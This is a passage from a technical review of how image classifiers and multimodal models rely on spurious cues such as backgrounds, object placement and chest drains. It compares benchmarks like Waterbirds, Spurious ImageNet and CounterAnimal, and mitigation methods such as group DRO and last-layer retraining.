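| Swin-Tiny | 81% | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78% | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| DeiT-Small | 80% | 0.94 | 0.20 |

EfficientNet-B4's core accuracy is 9 points higher than Inception-V4's, but it loses slightly more accuracy when the background changes. The 0.01 difference in that loss is too small to matter, so the swap test doesn't show that either model makes better use of the object.

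The result for Wide ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small is more surprising. Wide ResNet-50 had higher core accuracy and a higher RCS, and general resistance to noise could not explain its advantage. Yet both models lost about 6 points when the backgrounds were swapped. The models therefore respond differently to noise in the background, but they may not differ in how much they use the background to choose a label.

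The two kinds of test agree for adversarially trained ResNets. Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the object focus of a ResNet-50 from 0.93 to 0.88 and that of a Wide ResNet-50 from 0.94 to 0.91. Accuracy also fell by 10 to 12 points, which would tend to widen the gap. Newer designs did not show the same effect. For example, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, has an object focus of 0.95, the same as the standard version.

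The difference between DeiT and ViT largely disappears. The small versions both have an object focus of 0.94. DeiT scores higher among the tiny versions (0.90 against 0.87), and ViT scores higher among the base versions (0.96 against 0.95).

### Why the tests disagree about transformers

Singla and colleagues concluded from their noise test that transformers depend more on spurious features than convolutional networks do. Hesse and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction when they compared 46 transformers with 46 convolutional networks of nearly the same size. Both groups averaged 81% accuracy, and average object focus was 0.93 for the transformers and 0.92 for the convolutional networks.

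The strength of the noise probably explains part of the disagreement. Singla and colleagues used only one strength, 0.25. If they scaled pixel values from 0 to 1, that equals 64 on the scale used for RIVAL10, close to the second-weakest of the seven levels. Transformers did worst relative to ResNets at the weak levels.

Weak noise leaves most backgrounds recognisable, so a classifier can still use them. Strong noise, grey backgrounds and swapped backgrounds hide or replace the original background information, and transformers did comparatively well in all three tests. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that changing one region of an image affects the processing of other regions less in a transformer than in a ResNet.

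RCS also includes errors that noise did not cause, which adds to the disagreement. DeiT-Small mislabelled 12.9% of the images with noise on the object and 6.9% without noise. For Wide ResNet-50, the figures were 18.6% and 6.9%. Errors unrelated to the noise thus make up over half of DeiT-Small's total but just over a third of Wide ResNet-50's. They pull RCS towards zero most strongly for models that resist noise well, as many transformers do.

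The two studies also compared different convolutional networks. Singla and colleagues included many ResNets, while Hesse and colleagues left designs from before 2020 out of this comparison. Many of the remaining networks were RegNetY models, whose standard versions have an object focus of only 0.86 to 0.92. A standard ResNet-50 has 0.93 and a ResNet-152 has 0.94, both at or above the transformer average.

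Hesse and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because they could not control every difference between the groups. Some networks also appear more than once in the matched groups. The gap between the groups was statistically significant, but the test counts each repeat as new evidence and so overstates the certainty. The swap test is therefore weak evidence that transformers are better in this respect, but it is evidence against the claim that they are generally worse.

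### Object size and position

The effect of a new background also depends on the size and position of the object. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) found that most ImageNet objects lie near the centre of the image and fill about half of it on average. Models are therefore trained on few small objects near the edge.

To test the effect, they cut objects out of ImageNet's validation images along rectangular boxes and used an image-editing model to fill the holes. They then shrank each object to one of three sizes and pasted it into the centre or the top right corner, on either its own background or a random one. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-50 and for ConvNeXt-Base, whose ordinary accuracies are 80.2% and 85.9%.

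| Model | Object's share of image | Own background, centre | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 62.2% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 6% | 45.8% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 25% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 14% | 74.4% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 6% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

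A random background lowers ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 12 points when a centred object fills a quarter of the image and by 39 points when it fills a sixteenth. How much a model seems to rely on the background can therefore depend on how large the objects in the test photographs are. Typical object size also differs between classes, which may account for some of the class differences in RIVAL10. When Fatima and colleagues removed the objects, classes with small or off-centre objects tended to be easier to recognise from the background alone, though the correlation was weak.

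The object's position can reverse which of two classifiers is more accurate. CoAtNet, which combines convolutions with the attention layers of a transformer, has an ordinary accuracy of 83.6%, and the transformer MViTv2-Small has 83.8%. With random backgrounds and objects that fill a quarter of the image, MViTv2-Small is 2.6 points more accurate when the object is in the centre, but CoAtNet is 6.6 points more accurate when it is in the corner. The same reversal occurs at the two smaller object sizes.

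These results also complicate the comparison between transformers and convolutional networks. With centred objects that fill a quarter of the image, the ResNet-50 loses 17 points when the background is random, while MViTv2-Small loses 23 and Hiera, another transformer, loses 27. When the object fills only 14% of the image, the ResNet-50 no longer has an advantage over MViTv2-Small. In the study of 326 models, MViTv2-Small and a fully fine-tuned Hiera-B both have a higher object focus than the standard ResNet-50. These are too few models to settle the comparison, but the ranking clearly depends on how researchers build the swapped images.

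A classifier with higher accuracy on the ordinary test can have lower accuracy on these images. Fatima and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, one of them trained on heavily altered copies of the training images, such as blends of two photographs. This version had an ordinary accuracy of 80.3%, against 76.1% for the plain version. But when the object filled a quarter of the image and was in the corner of a random background, it scored 36.4% and the plain version scored 46.6%. It was 7 points better than the plain version when the object was in the centre of its own background, so a test that kept the usual arrangement would not have shown this loss.

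The rectangular boxes are a weakness of the experiment because they include some of each object's original background. When the researchers used automatically drawn outlines instead, the ResNet-50's accuracy on large, centred objects with random backgrounds fell from 55.9% to 31.3%. They attribute the drop to inaccurate outlines, especially around small and thin objects such as insects, but the loss of the original background may also have contributed.

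Training can remove much of the effect. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of all the object sizes, positions and background types. For the smallest objects, accuracy on random backgrounds rose to 54.6% in the centre and 54.5% in the corner, compared with 62.3% in the centre of the original background. As with Core Risk Minimization, the training and test images were made with the same editing procedure, so the gain could be smaller on ordinary photographs of small objects in unusual places.

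## Unaltered photographs with and without the usual cue

Noise, grey patches and pasted backgrounds produce unnatural images. Comparing ordinary photographs with and without a class's usual cue avoids this problem, but the photographs may also differ in other ways, such as the object's size or pose.

### Ranking photographs by their spurious features

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang and colleagues ranked the images within each of 357 classes with the same neurons that had produced the masks of Salient ImageNet. An image's spuriosity is the average, over the spurious neurons of its class, of

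(activation on this image − mean activation in the class) / standard deviation in the class

An otter photograph with a spuriosity of 2 therefore activates the neurons for water about two standard deviations more strongly than the average otter photograph. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a neuron with large activations from dominating the ranking.

The spurious gap is the accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity minus the accuracy on the ten with the lowest. Most models had not seen these validation images in training, unlike the images in the noise tests on Salient ImageNet. All 89 models that Wang and colleagues tested were less accurate on the images without the cue, by about 10 to 30 percentage points.

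The gap depended more on the class than on the model. When the researchers averaged the gap for each class over all models, and for each model over all classes, the variance between classes was 3.1 times the variance between models. Classes with a large gap for one model also tended to have a large gap for the others, with an average correlation of 0.69 between two models' class gaps. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's reliance on spurious features depends far more on its training data than on how developers train it.

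If so, two equally accurate models trained on ImageNet should usually rely on much the same cues, and the choice between them would matter less than the noise tests suggest. But both figures probably overstate how similar the models are, because all the models classify the same 20 photographs per class. One very difficult photograph changes the gap for its class by 10 points in every model that mislabels it, but changes a model's average gap over 357 classes by only 0.03 points. Difficult photographs can therefore increase both the variance between classes and the correlation between models, even if the cue has nothing to do with the errors. And with a correlation of 0.69, one model's class gaps explain only about half of the variation in another's (0.69² = 0.48).

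Averaging over classes can hide some of a model's reliance on cues, because negative gaps cancel positive ones even though both can result from using the cue. In 15.7% of the classes, the average gap was negative, meaning that models did worse when the cue was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the images where the cue, the body of a car, was strongest. Such photographs often show a whole car, and ImageNet has separate classes for cars.

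Wang and colleagues also examined whether some models did better without the cue than their accuracy with it would predict. They fitted a straight line to the results of all 89 models and measured each model's distance from it:

effective robustness = accuracy without the cue − accuracy predicted from images with the cue

Zero-shot CLIP models were well above the line and adversarially trained ResNets were below it. The other groups differed little on average, so equal accuracy with the cue usually meant similar accuracy without it.

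CLIP did well here despite its low RCS under noise, possibly because the ranked cues come from ImageNet, while CLIP learned from other images. When developers fitted a new final layer to CLIP using ImageNet's labels, much of its advantage disappeared, which is consistent with this explanation.

Two versions of the same model can have similar validation accuracy but very different spurious gaps. Wang and colleagues retrained the final layers of five models on the 100 training images per class with the lowest spuriosity. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, while validation accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points. Retraining on randomly chosen images did not close the gap. However, part of the reduction came from lower accuracy on images with the cue.

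### Hard ImageNet

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi) covers the 15 classes for which workers had found no core feature, such as "ski", "snorkel" and "howler monkey". It provides hand-drawn outlines for 19,097 training images and 750 validation images of these classes, and ranks the training images by the strength of their cues. A ResNet-50 was much less accurate on low-ranked images, such as images of skis without snow or skiers, and of snorkels without water or people.

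The outlines also made it possible to remove the object. The transformer DeiT-Small still chose the original label from 1,000 possible labels for more than half of the images, several times as often as for the easier classes of RIVAL10. RFS was often negative, meaning that noise in the background reduced accuracy more than noise on the object.

The objects in Hard ImageNet are smaller and further from the centre of the photograph than those in RIVAL10, so the standard centre crop sometimes removes the object completely, as in some "puck" and "balance beam" images. A model can then raise its clean accuracy by using the surroundings.

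The ordinarily retrained models from the test of Core Risk Minimization are consistent with this. DeiT-Small was more accurate than the ResNet-50 on unaltered images, but it did not use the background less, since it chose the original label more often when the object was greyed out. Two models are too few to establish a pattern.

### Photographs that show the cue without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, from their search for photographs that show a cue without the object. It has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. The photographs for "flagpole", for example, show US flags without a pole. The researchers included a photograph only if two people agreed that the object was absent and at least two of four classifiers chose the class anyway.

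The researchers compared these photographs with ordinary validation images of the same class. With 50 validation images and 75 photographs of the cue, there are 3,750 possible pairs per class. The score is an AUC, as in the study of retina photographs:

score = share of pairs in which the image with the object gets the higher probability for the class

A model's overall score is the average over the 100 classes. A score of 1 means the model separates the two kinds of image perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

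More accurate models generally had higher scores, but some models with similar accuracy differed considerably:

| Lower-scoring model | Accuracy | Score | Higher-scoring model | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 82.0% | 0.783 | ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 0.748 | DeiT3-Small, with extra training data | 83.1% | 0.845 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | EfficientNet-B7 | 84.9% | 0.834 |
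| ConvNeXtV2-L | 86.1% | 0.845 | EfficientNet-B5, with extra training data | 86.1% | 0.924 |

ConvNeXtV2-L ranked 15.5% of the pairs in the wrong order, while the EfficientNet-B5 with the same accuracy got 7.6% wrong. A more accurate model can also score lower. ResNet-101 was 1.6 points more accurate than ResNet-50, but its score was 0.103 lower. These comparisons are among the more extreme in a large set of models, and the study gives no error margins for the scores.

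Training data probably explain part of the differences. ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more labels, has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders. A ViT-B/16 first trained on this collection scored 0.917, and one trained only on the usual 1,000 classes scored 0.850. The first model's accuracy was also higher, at 86.0% against 81.1%. But extra data did not always help. Two ResNet-50 networks with an accuracy of 81.2% scored 0.851 and 0.850, although one had also been trained on a billion Instagram images.

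The researchers selected photographs that misled at least two of four classifiers: an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B. Models similar to these may therefore score lower than they would on a random sample. This could affect ConvNeXt-L, whose score is almost the same as ConvNeXt-B's (0.802).

Neuhaus and colleagues also applied their correction, which removes the contribution of known spurious features from the class scores, to other models. For VOLO-D5, the most accurate of the models trained only on ImageNet, the score rose from 0.882 to 0.907 while accuracy stayed at 87.1%. They then tested the correction on 30 photographs of cues, collected without using any classifier. Their adversarially trained network chose the class associated with the cue for 21 of them before the correction and 7 after.

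### Common and uncommon backgrounds

The cues in Spurious ImageNet come from ImageNet's training images. *From What to How* (2025) reused 50 of these cues and found that CLIP was less affected by spurious cues than linear classifiers. CLIP had more trouble with ambiguous names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and with text inside images.

Tests built from ImageNet may miss the cues that CLIP learned from its own training data. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore built CounterAnimal, a test based on the errors of a CLIP model. They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share observations of wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they compared the backgrounds on which the model was most and least accurate, and kept the animal if accuracy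 differed by more than 5 points. CounterAnimal contains 7,174 photographs with "easy" backgrounds and 5,926 with "hard" ones, covering 45 ImageNet classes.

For polar bears, the CLIP model was 97.6% accurate on snow and 70.9% on grass. The easier background is usually the more common one. A sample of CLIP-style training images contained 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. Arctic foxes were one exception, appearing slightly more often on grass (26) than on snow (23).

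Some CLIP models that tied on the easy backgrounds differed on the hard ones. Three had an accuracy of about 73% on the easy backgrounds:

| CLIP model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's own collection | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% |

The ImageNet-trained models differed less. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-L/32 had accuracies of 81.2% to 81.8% on the easy backgrounds and 66.1% to 68.2% on the hard ones. This fits the finding from the spuriosity rankings that models trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses.

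Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that ImageNet-trained models generally lost less accuracy than CLIP models on the hard backgrounds, which they had selected because a CLIP model did badly on them. The result reversed when they selected backgrounds with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 instead. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for two pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy on the original easy backgrounds.

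| Model | Easy backgrounds, original test | Loss, backgrounds selected with CLIP | Loss, backgrounds selected with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 88.6% | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, filtered data | 88.6% | 9.4 | 9.7 |

Averaged over the two tests, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 lost 14.2 points and the CLIP ViT-L/14 lost 14.6. ConvNeXt-B lost 11.3 and the CLIP ViT-H/14 lost 9.6. Neither kind of training has a clear advantage here. A test built around one model's errors is also a poor basis for comparing that model with models trained on other data.

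The selection also depended on the caption, which was "A photo of" followed by the name of the animal. Averaging over 80 different captions instead of using one reduced the loss from 30.2 to 23.5 points for the CLIP model used in the selection.

Only part of the loss on CounterAnimal comes from the background itself. When Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey, the loss shrank for one CLIP model but stayed at about 10 and 6 points for two others. *Concept Regions Matter* attributes much of the loss to differences in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar animals. For example, CounterAnimal's easy photographs of vultures show them against the sky and the hard ones show them in trees, so a vulture's pose and outline probably change along with its background.

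The training method may matter less than the data. Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on objects with coloured backgrounds, where each class had its own colour in 80% of the training images. With CLIP's usual training method, accuracy was 97.9% on similar images but 21.0% when the colours were associated with other classes. With ordinary training on labels, the figures were 94.8% and 1.3%. When the CLIP captions also named the background colour, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 97.1% on similar images, but from 21.0% to 1.7% on images with the changed colours. With a ResNet-50 as the image network, accuracy on the changed colours was below 1% with either kind of caption.

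### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model can answer written questions about images. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) applied the spurious gap to such models. For each object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 cues, such as a road for "fire hydrant". An object detector then ranked the photographs by how clearly each cue appeared. The researchers asked the model in three wordings whether the object was present, and compared its answers for the photographs at the two ends of each ranking.

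They did this for photographs with the object and for photographs without it. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the table gives the share of "yes" answers, averaged over the classes.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
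| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Every model recognised fewer objects without the cue, and more often reported absent objects with it. Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA 1.6 recognised objects about equally well, but their rates of false reports with the cue ranged from 13.5% to 21.8%. Hosseini and colleagues caution against comparing the models directly from these results. They chose the cue with the largest gap separately for each model and class, so the models did not all face the same photographs. Choosing the largest of many gaps also tends to exaggerate its size, although the gaps exceeded those from a random baseline.

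Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, is the newest model in the study, but it was not consistently less dependent on cues than the older Qwen2-VL. Its recognition gap was smaller on COCO (10.5 against 15.2 points) but larger on 100 ImageNet classes (13.8 against 6.7) and on Hard ImageNet (9.7 against 5.9). The version tested is fairly small, with 9 billion parameters, and the study does not include the largest current models.

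Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. When Hosseini and colleagues told LLaVA to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds, its rate of false reports with the cue rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. When they asked it to describe the image first, the rate fell to 5.6%, but the model also recognised fewer objects without the cue (72.0% instead of 85.2%). Part of the dependence on the cue arises before the language model processes the image. Simple classifiers that the researchers fitted to the output of an image-processing component also had a gap, averaging about 6 points for Hard ImageNet.

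## Accuracy by subgroup: Waterbirds and chest X-rays

When researchers know which cue each test image shows, they can calculate a classifier's accuracy for every combination of object and cue. With ordinary photographs, they rarely know in advance which cue matters, so Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds, in which they controlled the cue (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019).

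The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The researchers cut the birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a lake, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background:

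| Subgroup | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

In the test set, half of the birds of each type appear on each background, so the combinations that are rare in training have enough images to measure accuracy reliably. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the four subgroup accuracies by their shares of the training set, so the average reflects performance on a test set with the same mix as the training set. Mislabelling every waterbird on land would lower this average by only 1.2 percentage points.

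They used a second dataset, CelebA, to study a cue in real photographs. The classifier has to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond or dark, and the cue is the person's gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.9%) show blond men.

### Training for the worst subgroup

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so the 56 waterbirds on land have little influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimises the average loss of whichever subgroup is doing worst:

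minimise the largest value, over all subgroups g, of the average loss on g

The procedure keeps a weight for each subgroup and raises it when the loss on that subgroup is high, so that images from that subgroup change the network more. The procedure requires a subgroup label for every training image, but not for the images the network later classifies.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the two objectives on ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. They trained the networks with standard settings, with a strong penalty on large weights, or for a single pass through the training data. The table shows test accuracy.

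| Dataset and settings | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, single pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
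| CelebA, single pass | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

After one pass through the Waterbirds training data, the two networks differ by 0.6 points in average accuracy and by 79.3 points in worst-group accuracy. They have the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs. The network with the higher average accuracy misclassifies almost every image in its worst subgroup, so choosing by average accuracy alone would select it.

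Under standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. The networks labelled nearly every training image correctly, including the rare ones, so almost no loss remained to reduce in any subgroup. The strong penalty and the single pass each prevent such a close fit. Ordinary training then loses accuracy on the rare images, while group DRO preserves it.

Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 97.0% average accuracy and 63.7% worst-group accuracy, and group DRO reached 93.5% and 91.4%. A simpler method, which draws training images from the four subgroups equally often, reached 95.1% and 88.0%. Most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy therefore does not require group DRO's objective.

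However, on images with the same mix as the training set, the network trained with group DRO makes about twice as many errors as the ordinary one (6.5% against 3.0%). The tuning also relied on a validation set with balanced backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning to be harder and less reliable when the validation set is as skewed as the training set.

### Why training uses the background

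The label in Waterbirds depends only on the bird, so a classifier could ignore the background and still be perfectly accurate. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, offer two explanations of why classifiers trained in the ordinary way use cues like the background. They prove both for linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of features.

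One explanation is that the background lets the classifier fit the training images with smaller weights. Many linear classifiers can label the same training images correctly. Long training tends towards the one with the smallest weights that still gives every image a score on the correct side of zero and at least 1 away from it. A large set of images usually requires larger weights than a small one, probably because it contains more hard cases.

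A made-up example shows the effect. Let y be +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, x a measurement of the bird that has the same sign as y, and b the background, +1 for water and −1 for land. The classifier's score is wx + sb, and training requires y × score to be at least 1 for every image. Suppose the hardest of the many images with a matching background has yx = 0.1, and the hardest of the few with the wrong background has yx = 1.

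A classifier that ignores the background needs w = 10, so the sum of its squared weights is 100. If it uses the background, it must satisfy

0.1w + s ≥ 1 for images with the matching background

w − s ≥ 1 for images with the wrong background

The smallest solution is w = 1.82 and s = 0.82, with a sum of squares of only 4.0. Training therefore produces the classifier that uses the background, although both classifiers label every training image correctly. On a new image with the wrong background, this classifier is right only if yx is above 0.45 (0.82/1.82). A classifier like this can fit all 56 training images of waterbirds on land and still misclassify many new ones.

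Nagarajan and colleagues give general limits for the weight s on the cue. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the images with the wrong background, divided by the size needed to fit all images, in both cases without using the cue. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1

When the rare images are few and easy to fit, r is close to 0 and s must be close to 1 or larger. When they are as hard to fit as the whole set, r is close to 1 and s must be close to 0. In the example, r is 0.1, so s must be between 0.37 and 9.

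The other explanation is that training stops too early to remove the cue. If the background matches the bird in a share p of the images, the first steps of training change its weight in proportion to

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is 0.9 when p is 0.95 and zero when the backgrounds are balanced. With further training, the influence of the background relative to the bird falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving it can require increasing training from 100 steps to 10,000.

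To test this separately, Nagarajan and colleagues started with a balanced dataset and duplicated the images that had the usual cue until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no new hard cases, so the first explanation does not apply. The networks trained on the copies still relied more on the cue. These experiments used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with added cues, so they support the explanations for Waterbirds only by analogy.

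### Retraining only the last layer

A network that gives too much weight to the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) checked this by training ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds. They then tested each network on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background.

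| Training images with matching background | Worst group, usual images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds. The first network had learned what the birds look like, but a misleading background could outweigh that information.

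Kirichenko and colleagues then kept the layers that compute the features fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each subgroup. They compared the result with published figures for group DRO:

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
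| Ordinary, then new last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The new last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, using features the network already had. The comparison with group DRO is not quite even, because group DRO needs subgroup labels for the whole training set. The new last layer needs them only for the validation images, but it is also trained on those images.

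Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to compare the features learned by different training methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After the researchers retrained the last layer of both models, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. Group DRO's advantage had therefore come mainly from how its last layer weighted the features. Across six datasets, two of them text, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after this retraining.

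Two networks can have equally good features but very different worst-group accuracy, because their last layers weight those features differently. A developer with a small balanced set of images may be able to repair a low-scoring network easily by retraining its last layer, but someone who must use the network as it is has to accept its low accuracy on the worst group. Low core accuracy is ambiguous in the same way, since it also depends on both the features and the last layer.

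Average accuracy was more informative about the features than about the finished classifier. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Networks with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining, but the relationship was less regular before retraining. On CelebA, the best worst-group accuracy before retraining was 51%, from a ResNet-101 with 95.45% average accuracy. A ConvNeXt-XLarge had higher average accuracy, 96.2%, but lower worst-group accuracy.

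Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that the earlier layers have lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by fitting the new classifier to features from all layers. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that their method worked poorly on images of a simple digit above a car or truck, where each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle in training.

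### Waterbirds and stronger pretrained models

Many of the features a network uses to recognize birds may come from its earlier training on other images. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to balanced Waterbirds images, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. The network's worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. A ConvNeXt-Large trained on a larger version of ImageNet reached 94% with the same method, and training the whole network on Waterbirds raised that only to 94.3%.

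The larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for many of the birds in Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a training method learns features.

Strong pretrained models can still rely on the background if their last layer is trained on skewed data. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of only 58.1% on Waterbirds for a linear classifier fitted to the features of a CLIP model, although its average accuracy, weighted by the training shares, was 97.4%. Sagawa and colleagues had reported similar figures, 60.0% and 97.3%, for a ResNet-50 seven years earlier. When Nadir and colleagues gave the rare subgroups more weight, worst-group accuracy rose to 79.4%. Izmailov and colleagues, by contrast, reached 88.9% by training a whole ConvNeXt-Large on the skewed images in the ordinary way.

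### Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs

Similar cues occur in medical images even when a dataset's creators don't add them. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, and doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) found that most of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in their data showed a drain. The classifier they tested performed far worse on pneumothorax cases without a drain than it did overall.

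The cases without drains matter most, because a patient with a drain has already been treated. A hospital that wants to catch untreated pneumothorax early would learn little from the overall score.

Studies of this kind often report AUC, which compares the scores of diseased and healthy patients in pairs. If d is the share of pneumothorax images that show a drain, and all comparisons use the same healthy patients, then

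overall AUC = d × AUC(with drain) + (1 − d) × AUC(without drain)

Suppose 80% of the pneumothorax images show a drain, and the AUC is 0.95 for these and 0.70 for the rest. The overall AUC is then 0.90, which looks good even though the model does poorly on untreated patients. Izmailov and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests on chest X-rays by reporting the lower of the two subgroup AUCs.

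Untreated cases may also be harder to see, so a lower score without drains does not prove that the model uses the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence. The model was consistently more confident that an image showed a pneumothorax when a drain was present, including in patients without a pneumothorax. This held for both sexes and in more than one dataset.

Retraining the last layer may help less on chest X-rays than on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues found that it often brought no improvement on their X-ray data, and they suggest that the networks already weighted their features well. If so, part of the weaker performance on images without drains comes from the features or from the difficulty of the cases.

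Drains remain a standard test case. *SpurCon* includes an experiment on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, with any visible medical device as the cue. The training images in each class were split by whether they showed a device, with about 98% in one group and 2% in the other. The test images were balanced.

| Classifier on pretrained medical features | Average, balanced test | Average, training mix | Worst group |
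|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 75.9% | 35.6% |
| Rare subgroups weighted more | 80.0% | 84.4% | 71.0% |

On the chest X-rays, unlike on Waterbirds, giving more weight to the rare subgroups also raised average accuracy, even with the subgroups in their training proportions. Raising worst-group accuracy therefore does not always lower average accuracy.

A low worst-group accuracy does not by itself show that a classifier failed because it relied on the cue. In the same study, the ordinary classifier for photographs of skin lesions, with rulers as the cue, had an average accuracy of 98.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. That is a serious failure, and it is not visible in the average. But a classifier that called every lesion benign would also score 0% on malignant ones, whether or not it used the rulers, and its average would still be high if malignant lesions are rare.

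### Marks that identify the hospital

A cue can also reveal where an X-ray was taken. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network trained to detect pneumonia relied on metal markers specific to each hospital. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the share of patients with pneumonia also differed between hospitals. Recognising the hospital therefore helped to predict the disease.

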